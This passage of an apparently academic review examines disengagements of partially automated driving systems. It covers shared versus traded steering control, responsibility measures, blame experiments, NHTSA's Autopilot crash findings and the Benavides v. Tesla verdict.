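The other prediction concerns drivers who learn to avoid the car's penalties. To avoid being locked out of the system for the rest of the drive, one respondent switches it off by hand when it warns about speeding, passes the other cars and then switches it back on. If this is common, manual disengagements just before speeding should become more frequent among drivers once the system has locked them out for speeding. A software update that removes the lockout should reverse this increase.

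Gao and Lee's model would not predict this, because a driver learns nothing new about how well the car drives from a lockout for speeding. In the records, automation-initiated disengagements would fall and driver-initiated ones would rise. Readers could easily mistake this for drivers becoming less happy with the car's driving, when they had only learned where its limits were.

Testing this would require tracking the same drivers for several weeks and recording their speed, their lockouts and whether the driver or the system initiated each disengagement. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, used a similar design to study attention. Over a month, they observed 14 people new to partial automation before, during and after Autopilot's attention reminders and lockouts. A study of speeding would probably need many more drivers, since some may go a month without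 a lockout.

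## The view that control should be shared by degrees

When a car drifts slightly, the driver may want to make only a slight correction. In many cars, however, a firm pull on the wheel switches off the automatic steering, and the driver suddenly has to steer alone. Advocates of shared control blame many disengagements on this design. They argue that because engineers have made control all-or-nothing, the driver cannot adjust the steering a little and leave the automation on.

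The argument does not apply to every disengagement. A driver who switches the system off for fun wants full control. Sharing the steering would also make little difference when a driver takes over by braking, which is how most disengagements in Wang and Zhou's smaller sample began.

### Traded and shared control

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control from trading it in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Inagaki also distinguished the two in 2003. Lu and colleagues followed him and gave each party's input an adjustable weight when control is shared.

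*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) grew out of classroom debates. In it, Abbink argues for sharing control, de Winter argues for trading it, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. Abbink objects that trading requires the driver to supervise for long periods and then drive at short notice, perhaps after losing track of the traffic or of what the system is doing. A driver who never stops handling the wheel should notice a problem sooner.

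A car can combine traded and shared control. If adaptive cruise control holds the speed while a motor gently pulls the wheel toward the lane centre, the driver has handed speed control to the car but shares the steering with it. A lane-departure warning is not shared control, because the driver still does all the steering.

### Two parties on one steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same wheel or pedal, whose position directly controls the car. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes how this works for steering. The automation calculates a steering angle and pulls the wheel toward it, like a spring. The driver can relax and let the wheel turn, resist, or push the same way. The driver can feel from the pull what the automation is about to do, and the software can measure the driver's resistance as a signal.

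Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness of this imaginary spring the "level of haptic authority". A weak spring gives little help, while a very stiff one is effectively ordinary automatic steering, because the driver cannot overpower it. They recommend keeping the force below the most a driver can exert, so that the automation steers when the driver relaxes but the driver can override it by pushing hard enough.

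In one design, the accelerator pedal stiffens as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead, which discourages the driver from pressing it. However stiff the pedal becomes, it cannot make the car go by itself, so the automation never takes over control of the speed and there is nothing to disengage.

Some systems instead combine the driver's and the automation's commands electronically, so the wheel's position no longer determines where the car goes. Abbink and colleagues object that drivers of these systems cannot easily tell what the automation is contributing, or when to disagree with it.

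### How the driver's share can rise without a switch-off

A simplified model treats the driver as a spring too. Each party pulls the wheel toward its preferred angle, and the wheel settles where the pulls balance. If we ignore friction and the wheel's own tendency to return to centre, the result is a weighted sum:

steering angle = w × driver's angle + (1 − w) × automation's angle

The driver's weight, w, is the driver's stiffness divided by the sum of the driver's and the automation's stiffnesses. The driver raises w by gripping harder, and the automation can raise it by reducing its own stiffness.

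Suppose the automation's target wheel angle in the roadworks example is 2 degrees right, toward the cones, and the driver's is 4 degrees left. Counting left as positive, equal weights give 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 degree left. Stiffness in the table is in newton metres (Nm) per degree.

| Situation | Driver's stiffness | Automation's stiffness | Driver's weight | Wheel angle | Each party's torque |
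|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light grip | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5° right | 0.9 Nm |
| Firmer grip | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1° left | 1.8 Nm |
| Very firm grip | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.5° left | 2.7 Nm |
| Firmer grip, automation eases off | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 2.5° left | 0.9 Nm |

The automation stays on throughout. With a light grip, the wheel still points slightly toward the cones, and it turns away from them once the driver's weight passes one third. The steering angle is the same in the last two rows, but the driver works three times as hard in the first of the two. Comfortable steering therefore requires that the driver can overpower the automation and that the automation gives way at the right moments.

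### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Somebody has to decide who may change these weights. Flemisch and others proposed principles for this in 2012, and Lu and colleagues later drew on them. The principles concern four things:

- **Ability** is having the means and skill to perceive the situation, choose an action and carry it out.
- **Authority** is what a party may do. It includes the authority to control the car and, separately, the authority to change how the parties divide control.
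- **Control** is the influence a party actually exerts.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to act properly, and being answerable afterwards.

A party should have no more authority than it has ability, and no more responsibility than its authority and ability allow. The party with more control should carry more of the responsibility. A machine's share should fall to the people and companies behind it. The clearest violation would be a system that does all the work while its user remains responsible for everything. Supervised driving automation comes fairly close to this, although the driver still has to watch the road.

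The HAVEit prototypes followed most of these rules. In normal driving, the automation could suggest a different division of control, but only the driver could make the change. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the automation could take over, but the driver could still override it. This gave authority to someone who might be unable to use it well, an inconsistency the designers accepted because the law required that drivers always be able to override the system. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that the human must have final authority in some contexts but not all.

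The driver and the automation can also operate on conflicting assumptions about who has control. If both try to steer, they push against each other, which is annoying but noticeable. If each leaves control to the other, nobody steers. HAVEit guarded against this by keeping the automation in control until the driver clearly signaled a takeover, such as by applying force to the wheel or pressing a button.

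### How the parties settle a conflict

Arbitration is the procedure for combining or choosing between conflicting inputs. In haptic shared control, some arbitration happens automatically through the balance of forces, but the software can also change its target or how firmly it pulls.

A system that always pulls toward the centre of the current lane will resist a driver who wants to leave it. Abbink and colleagues describe a design that checks how hard the driver is pushing and whether the surroundings allow a lane change. If the push is strong enough and the surroundings allow it, the system targets the next lane and begins to help. To the driver, this feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator reduces the push needed.

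An obstacle straight ahead calls for a different response, because the driver may know better than the system which side is safe. The designers made the wheel less stiff around the straight-ahead position, or even made it push away from that position. The driver chooses a side, and the system then helps complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers with this support crashed less often than drivers steering manually and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

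Danger can also justify making the automation firmer. Abbink and colleagues' lane-keeping system pulled harder as the car approached the edge of the lane, on the assumption that the driver had failed to respond. This is sensible if the driver is distracted, but software cannot always determine from a disagreement alone whether the driver or the system is wrong. At roadworks, a system that followed the old lane markings would pull hardest against a driver steering correctly around the cones.

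### Adjusting automation to risk

A broader proposal is to adjust the amount of automation throughout the drive, according to the state of the driver, the road and the car. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, set out such a framework, named for the driver, the environment and the vehicle. It has three indexes, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Driver involvement** is the proportion of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. Drowsiness, distraction or unwillingness to drive lowers it.
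- **Environment complexity** is the proportion of those resources that a driver would need to drive safely in the current conditions. A pedestrian approaching a crossing may add more to it than a whole group chatting on the pavement.
- **Vehicle engagement** is the proportion of the automation's resources available. Only a Level 5 car can reach 1.

The car estimates the indexes, works out the risk, and activates or deactivates features to reduce it. These changes affect the driver, who may relax when the car does more, so the car estimates the indexes again, making the framework a closed loop. The car might let the driver do less on an easy road and need the driver to do more in complicated traffic.

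Halin and colleagues give a formula only for the simplified case in which the complexity of the environment stays fixed. They subtract each of the other two indexes from 1 to get a deficit, and then combine the deficits:

cumulative deficit = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1

If vehicle engagement is 0.6 and driver involvement is 0.7, the cumulative deficit is 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.3. A negative result means the driver and the car have resources to spare. If the lane markings fade and vehicle engagement drops to 0.2, the result is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, so the driver and the car together can no longer do the whole task. The car should act before this point, for example by making a safety stop.

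Adding the driver's and the car's values assumes that each can make up for what the other lacks, and Halin and colleagues acknowledge that this requires perfect cooperation. A driver and a car with 0.6 each would appear to have enough between them, but both could have missed the same cyclist.

Halin and colleagues do not report a test of the framework. They leave to future research the methods for estimating the indexes and the model that would calculate a risk from them. The framework still allows a car to adjust its automation by turning features on and off. Such a car could produce more disengagements than an ordinary one, though each would involve a smaller change.

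### Experiments comparing sharing with switching

In an experiment in *Highly Automated Driving* (Van Dintel, 2019), 30 people played Angry Birds in a motion simulator while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. At intervals, a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, and the car issued a takeover request when it was five or seven seconds away. Each person went through ten takeovers with traded control and ten with shared control, and the same driver input had a different effect under each.

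With traded control, a steering torque above 2 Nm or a moderate press of the brake switched the automation off. With shared control, the same inputs ended the speed control but left the steering partly assisted. The very firm grip in the table above, at 2.7 Nm, would therefore have fully disengaged the automation under traded control but changed the weights under shared control.

Drivers steered more steadily with shared control and moved out of the stationary vehicle's path sooner, but they also passed closer to it. Van Dintel suggests that the guidance was too slow because it always planned a four-second lane change. After a five-second warning, drivers took about two seconds to respond, so the wheel guided them along a path they could not complete in the three seconds left. Torque conflicts were also higher after the shorter warnings.

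Four collisions occurred with traded control and one with shared control, but this is poor evidence that sharing prevents crashes, because the drivers who crashed had not reacted in time and the two systems behaved identically until the driver intervened. Van Dintel also replaced the collision cases with averages from the same drivers' other takeovers, so the steering comparisons leave out the worst outcomes. Drivers did not rate either system as significantly more useful or satisfying than the other.

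In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) measured steering effort as 16 people tried immediate and gradual handovers in a simulator. The results suggested that steering assistance can work against drivers who start a transition themselves. With strong assistance, steering effort averaged 146 for drivers who had initiated the transition and 100 for those the car had asked to take over. With weak or no assistance, the averages were 92 and 87.

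The same drivers had half as many crashes in a later lane change after steering for 15 seconds as they did after steering for two. Maggi and colleagues recommend long, gradual handovers partly for this reason. But the comparison combined all the types of handover, including the immediate one, so it is better evidence for giving drivers extra time than for sharing control.

A test-track study by Petermeijer and others is closer to the roadworks case. As de Winter and colleagues describe it, the automation used the same control algorithm in both conditions and steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. They preferred shared control, which let them correct the path while the automation stayed on, although the wheel pushed back.

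### Objections and replies

Drivers complain most directly about fighting the wheel. Abbink and colleagues report such complaints from their own participants and propose that the automation follow paths like those drivers would choose. In the 2022 debate, de Winter replies that software will never predict drivers' intentions perfectly, so some conflicts will remain. He adds that drivers of cars already on sale trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable. The test-track result suggests that many drivers would still rather push against the wheel than lose the assistance, at least for a brief correction.

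De Winter also considers the benefits too small. In one simulator study he cites, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 cm from the lane centre with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it, but they also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Abbink answers that the main purpose of sharing control is to keep drivers ready for a failure, not to make steering steadier. He points to an experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had been supervising the automation did not. De Winter considers such a failure just before a curve very rare.

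There is less evidence about attention over longer periods. Petermeijer notes that a driver may have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that researchers had done little work on overreliance or loss of skill during long-term use.

In an emergency, keeping the driver involved can be harmful. De Winter starts from a simulator study of steering around a pedestrian and assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He calculates 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act when a human no longer can. De Winter thinks this conveniently removes the best counterexample. His figures are a good argument for letting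 a car take over in the last second before a crash, but they are less relevant to ordinary disengagements, in which the driver has time to act and may have noticed something the car has not.

Shared control also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a driver supplied 60% of the steering and the car hit a cone, it would be odd to hold the driver 60% responsible, since the driver may have been correcting the automation's mistake. Abbink replies that the law already makes drivers responsible in supervised cars, so the design should keep them able to act. He agrees that trading control is better once a manufacturer accepts responsibility while the system is on. This rule is reasonable for choosing a design, but it does not settle how to divide the blame after a crash.

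Shared control also has no obvious moment to record as the takeover. In the table's example, an engineer could log a takeover when the wheel turns away from the cones, when the driver's weight reaches one half or when the torque passes 2 Nm. Each rule gives a different time, and a driver who never grips very firmly would not trigger the last one. Advocates of shared control can reply that a continuous record of the forces from the driver and the automation would show when the disagreement started, while a switch gives a precise time only for the switch-off.

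Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that either the human or the automation should control a task, and that anything in between causes problems. De Winter and colleagues end with a compromise. They expect trading to work best on simple roads, sharing in moderately complex conditions, and manual driving to be necessary in the most complex ones. Their curves are hypothetical, but roadworks on an otherwise simple motorway would be a good place to test them.

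### The car in the roadworks

With shared steering, the driver would have felt the wheel begin to turn toward the cones, possibly before seeing the car move. A firmer grip would have given the driver's input more weight, and the car would have moved away from the cones without the driver switching anything off, so the log would contain no disengagement.

Shared steering would also have made a startled grip less disruptive. A driver who clutches the wheel in fright may only be holding it still, which in the spring model means pulling it toward its current angle. This would slow the drift without turning the car away from the cones. Shared steering would also have kept some of the resistance that vanished when the automation switched off, so the driver would have been less likely to turn the wheel too far.

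If the automation kept mistaking the faded markings for the edge of the lane, the driver would have to steer against it through the whole of the roadworks. Many drivers would probably switch it off after the first few hundred metres.

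## Does the party that ends the automation cause the disengagement?

The log entry for the roadworks example, "driver takeover", supports only the conclusion that the driver initiated the transition. It doesn't establish that a danger triggered the transition, that the driver caused the disengagement, or that the driver would have been responsible if the car had hit a cone. The initiator, trigger, cause and responsibility have to be identified separately.

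The party that ends the automation is almost always a cause of the disengagement, but rarely the only one. Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the event would have happened without it. The driver's grip on the wheel passes this test. So do the faded lane markings, without which the car would probably not have drifted, and the force threshold for switching off the automated steering, since a higher threshold would have left it on. The grip stands out mainly because a sensor in the steering measured it.

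Timing helps to identify which party initiated a disengagement, but little else. Drivers began to act before the automation switched off in 65.6% of the braking and steering takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, but this does not show what they were responding to or whether they needed to act.

### Comparing the causes in the roadworks

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier model that compares causes by giving each party a score of 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to the other parties' actions, that would make that party's action decisive.

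The disengagement depended on the driver's grip without any change to the situation, so N is 0 and the driver scores 1. If the drift alone would have made the driver grip the wheel, the passenger's gasp made no difference. It would have made a difference if the driver had missed the drift. That is one change, so N is 1 and the passenger scores 1/2. The engineer who set the force threshold and the road authority that let the markings fade each score 1. The scores add up to 3.5, so they are not shares of a whole. Douer and Meyer consider the model of limited use to designers because it analyzes one known sequence of actions after the fact and leaves out chance.

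The five accounts of disengagement each concentrate on different causes, and most of them have little to say about responsibility.

| Account | Initiator | Trigger | Main cause | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between two parties | Driver, or the software if its threshold rule counts | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Operator's decision | Driver | The drift | Trust in the car fell too far below the driver's self-confidence | Left open |
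| Fault | Driver | The drift | Weak lane detection, or poor decisions by the manufacturer and road authority | Suggests whoever could have prevented the fault |
| Two agents judging each other | Driver | The drift, the gasp or both | The driver's doubts about the car, and the passenger's reaction | Left open |
| Shared control | Driver | The drift | A switch that offers all of the steering or none | Limited by each party's ability and authority |

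The accounts nearly agree on which party initiates a disengagement but disagree on what causes it, in large part because they have different purposes. Predicting the next disengagement requires knowing what the driver believed, but repainting the road markings may do more to prevent it.

Responsibility also depends on what each party was supposed to do. Douer and Meyer distinguish "role responsibility", an operator's duties, from "causal responsibility", the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. The driver in the roadworks had a duty to watch the lane. But a startled person has little chance to choose the right steering force in 0.4 seconds, whereas the manufacturer had months to choose the threshold. If responsibility should not exceed ability, the driver is answerable for watching the road, and the manufacturer is answerable for a rule that let a steadying grip switch the system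 off.

### Would the automation have coped?

Engineers often ask a narrower question about a takeover, which is whether the automation would have handled the situation if the human had done nothing. If the car would have hit a cone, they count the takeover as necessary and look for a software fault. They can set the takeover aside as a precaution if the car would have found the lane again.

This test establishes whether somebody needed to take over, not why they did. Suppose the driver had not noticed the drift and gripped the wheel only because the passenger gasped at a text message. If the car was about to hit a cone, the takeover was necessary, but the danger was not why the driver acted. A driver may also respond sensibly to a real drift that the car would have corrected half a second later, in which case the takeover was unnecessary.

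Developers can run the test by replaying the takeover in simulation:

1. They collect the sensor recordings and the car's position and speed up to the moment of the takeover.
2. They restart the driving software at that moment and remove the human's input.
3. A model of the car converts the software's commands into movement.
4. Another model, or the original recording, determines how everybody else moves.
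5. The developers check whether the simulated car hits anything or breaks a traffic rule.

Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. The simplest method moves them along their recorded paths, but they were reacting to a car that a human had taken over. Suppose a test car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from a cyclist who is waiting to cross. The test driver takes over and brakes. A second later, the cyclist sees the car slowing and sets off, taking three seconds to cross the lane. In the replay, the software does not brake, so the car reaches the crossing after three seconds and hits the recorded cyclist, who is still in the lane. A real cyclist would probably have stayed at the kerb because the car was not slowing down.

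Developers can instead use simulated people who react to the car, but the result then depends on how alert those people are. A developer who assumes cyclists always notice a car and stop will find fewer necessary takeovers than one who assumes some are looking at their phones. Google's prediction that 13 of its test drivers' takeovers would otherwise have ended in a collision depended partly on assumptions like these.

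Cones are easier because they don't move, but replaying the roadworks would still have problems. Once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, its cameras would see the markings from a different angle, so the developers have to generate that view. They must also decide how long to run the simulation, because the car might pass the first cone safely and hit the fourth.

Only someone with the driving software and the recordings can run such a replay, usually the developer rather than outside researchers such as Wang and Zhou.

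### Measuring how much the human contributes

Douer and Meyer propose a measure that covers many events instead of reconstructing one. It expresses how much of the outcome remains uncertain to somebody who already knows everything the automation sensed, concluded and selected:

responsibility = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the automation together carry out. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which comes from the probability p of each possible outcome:

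H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's part is known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. A result of 0 means that the automation's part completely determines the outcome, and 1 means that knowing it does not help predict the outcome.

For example, suppose a car meets a long series of obstacles, and its software chooses to pass on the left or the right equally often. The driver can overrule it. To somebody who does not know the software's choice, each outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is one bit. If the driver departs from the software's choice 10% of the time, equally often in each direction, the remaining uncertainty is:

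−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.47 bits

Dividing by one bit gives a responsibility of 0.47. Other rates of departure give the following results.

| How often the driver departs from the software's choice | Driver's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

A driver who overrules the software one time in ten has much more than a tenth of the responsibility, because even occasional overrides make the outcome much harder to predict. In the bottom row, the driver always does the opposite of what the software selects. This driver decides every time which side the car passes on, yet scores zero because anyone who knows the software's choice can predict the outcome perfectly.

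Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a theoretical weapon system that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%, because a rational operator would nearly always follow software that good. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can leave that person with duties but very little influence. The same concern applies to a driver who supervises a car that rarely makes mistakes.

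The operator's share of responsibility was higher when the operator and the designers disagreed about how serious different errors were. When the software was three times as good as the operator, a large enough disagreement raised that share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who worries much more than the designers about hitting the wrong target will overrule the software more often, however accurate it is.

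For disengagements, the result depends heavily on how the analyst defines the outcome. If the outcome is whether the automated steering stays on, the driver's responsibility is 1, even if the driver switches it off only once in 1,000 km. This is because the software would always keep it on and nothing in its data predicts when the driver will switch it off, so knowing the automation's part removes no uncertainty about the outcome. If the outcome is instead which way the car steers from moment to moment, the same driver on the same roads could score close to 0.

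The measure also does not separate good interventions from bad ones. Two drivers who overrule the software 1% of the time both score 0.08 in the example above, even if one prevents a crash each time and the other causes a crash each time. A driver who sleeps through every trip scores 0, which may accurately describe the driver's influence but is a poor reason to excuse the driver.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The measure assumes that the human and the automation behave consistently over time, so it does not suit a driver still learning to use the system. It leaves out how long people have to react. It is an average over many events, so it cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a particular crash.

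### Whom people blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame for failures they could hardly control. In her metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies of how people assign blame. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened, steering into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian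 and the second driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver on a scale from 0 to 100.

When only one driver had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points, and whether the driver was human or a machine had no reliable effect. People are therefore likely to blame a human who wrongly takes over about as much as a machine that does the same.

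When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied widely.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description of a crash | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description of a crash | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 points |
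| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion because of its sample, and the difference it found is small. In the second study, participants gave the machine driver of a fully automated car an average rating of 75.6, but gave it 59.5 when a human was supervising, although the machine made the same mistake in both cases.

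In the first three studies, Awad and Levine combined ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver had caused the death. The combined results cannot show whether participants thought the human had contributed more to the death or simply deserved more blame for it.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, examined whether people take the driver's ability into account. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In every story, the car drove itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver had been watching the road, looking at the car's entertainment system or daydreaming, and each distraction had a shorter and a longer version.

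Participants held the driver mainly responsible. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below, according to estimates from a statistical model. They recognized that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash. But they did not blame drivers significantly less for seeming less able to prevent it, and they did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. It also made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream.

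Elish's idea fits these results better than it fits Awad and Levine's. The driver in Beckers and colleagues' stories had almost no time to respond and still took most of the blame. When both the machine and its human supervisor had failed in Awad and Levine's studies, the human shielded the machine from some of the blame, but the machine still received a good deal. When only the machine had failed, the human did not take the blame.

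Neither experiment shows that the blame was undeserved. Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants reasoned that the driver had chosen to use the system and agreed to supervise it. This is a fair criticism of a driver who was reading the news, but it is much less convincing for one who was daydreaming, because people find it very hard to keep their minds on a car that drives well for hours. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them about this difficulty. Both experiments also used imaginary crashes in which the driver failed to take over, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge an actual disengagement.

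### Crashes after last-second disengagements

The party that ends the automation can be an especially poor guide to the cause when the automation switches off just before a crash. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. It found that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control" less than one second before the first impact.

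A log of these events would show that the automation initiated the disengagement and that the driver was in control when the car hit something. But at 100 km/h, a car covers less than 30 metres in a second, so the driver has almost no chance to act. Most of the cars would probably still have crashed if Autopilot had stayed on. The important failures came earlier. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the car had detected hands on the wheel in every case.

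The software may have switched off late because it recognized the danger too late. NHTSA does not suggest that it switches off to shift the blame onto the driver, and doing so would not hide the crash from the regulator, because the US reporting rule covers systems that were on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

Drivers can also start a disengagement without knowing it. NHTSA examined 446 crashes in detail for *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published when it closed the investigation. In 55 of them, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel hard enough, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these 55, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

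The driver was the initiator in all 55 crashes, but these drivers had probably not decided to take over, and some may have thought the car was still steering. NHTSA named the drivers' inattention, "coupled with the Autopilot system design", as the key contributor. In the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, the lane-centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. The same accidental pull on the wheel would have been much less dangerous in those cars, which is good evidence that Tesla's design was also a cause of these crashes.

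### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the fault for a death between a driver and the manufacturer of his car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

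McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit for that type of road. The automation kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

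Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was roughly 46 metres away. The car displayed a visual alert without stating a cause for the abort. The software therefore initiated the disengagement, but the trigger is unknown. These facts explain little about the crash, because by then McGee was looking for his phone and the car had failed to brake.

McGee overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, but the two sides disagreed about whether doing so also disabled the automatic speed control and emergency braking. The word "override" can suggest a more deliberate choice than the evidence supports. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, US crash investigators used the word for a driver in Texas who pressed the accelerator all the way down before hitting a house.

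Both sides in the Benavides case relied on counterfactuals. The court recorded that they agreed McGee could have avoided the crash or made it less severe if he had supervised the car properly. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

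The plaintiffs asked what would have happened if Tesla had designed the system differently. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a country road. In three months, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he often restored it by stopping, shifting into park and driving on. The plaintiffs' experts argued that he had become complacent and was confused about what Autopilot could do.

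Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed a distracted driver (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom decided that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025). The jury could still consider whether Tesla had designed the car badly or failed to warn drivers.

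In August 2025, the jury found that both a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm (law firm Hanson Bridgett, 2025). It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The award against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The verdict only partly fits the blame experiments. The jury assigned more fault to the human, but it also found the manufacturer partly at fault. Awad and Levine had feared that juries would let manufacturers escape blame when both the driver and the car make mistakes. McGee is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, since he had about 11 seconds in which looking up would probably have prevented the crash.

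If McGee had been the one suing, the same division of fault could have left Tesla owing no damages, even though its design would have contributed just as much to the crash. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing.

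Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee alone caused the injuries. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

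## Can the automation be modelled as the human's equal?

Some models of disengagement treat the driver and the software as equals. Nordhoff and De Winter called them "equivalent agents" because either can start a disengagement. Nordhoff later proposed that automation should have accurate trust in both the human and itself, which would make the two more alike. However, a jury can divide the fault for a crash between a driver and a manufacturer, but it cannot assign any to the software.

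Lu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that only the driver can initiate an optional transition, because automation has no "free will" to act on a preference. They accept that artificial intelligence might eventually allow automation to initiate them too, but they connect this with synthetic consciousness and leave it out of their framework.

Both sides accept that a car's automation can switch itself off, but they disagree on whether this is enough like a driver's decision for one model to describe both. The answer depends on how well the automation and the driver can observe each other, whether each can recognize its own failures, and whether each has any choice about what to do next.

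### What each party can observe about the other

No sensor can detect what a driver is thinking. Mueller and colleagues point out that a vehicle can at best infer attention from behaviour, such as where the driver's hands and eyes are. The driver, similarly, cannot see how reliable the software's model of the road is and has to infer it from the car's movements and display. The automation and the driver are alike in this respect, but they make very different errors.

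Mueller and colleagues' month-long study of 14 new Autopilot users shows how inaccurate the car's inference can be. The cars relied on steering force, which a resting hand may not supply, and did not use their cabin cameras to monitor the driver. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 attention reminders, or about one every three miles.

At least one of the driver's hands was already on the wheel in 52% of the first-level reminders for which the researchers could see the hands. The figure was 67% for reminders that escalated. The system also locked drivers out 16 times, including 12 times for the same person. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of these lockouts, and in eight of them the hands were on the wheel when the first alert began.

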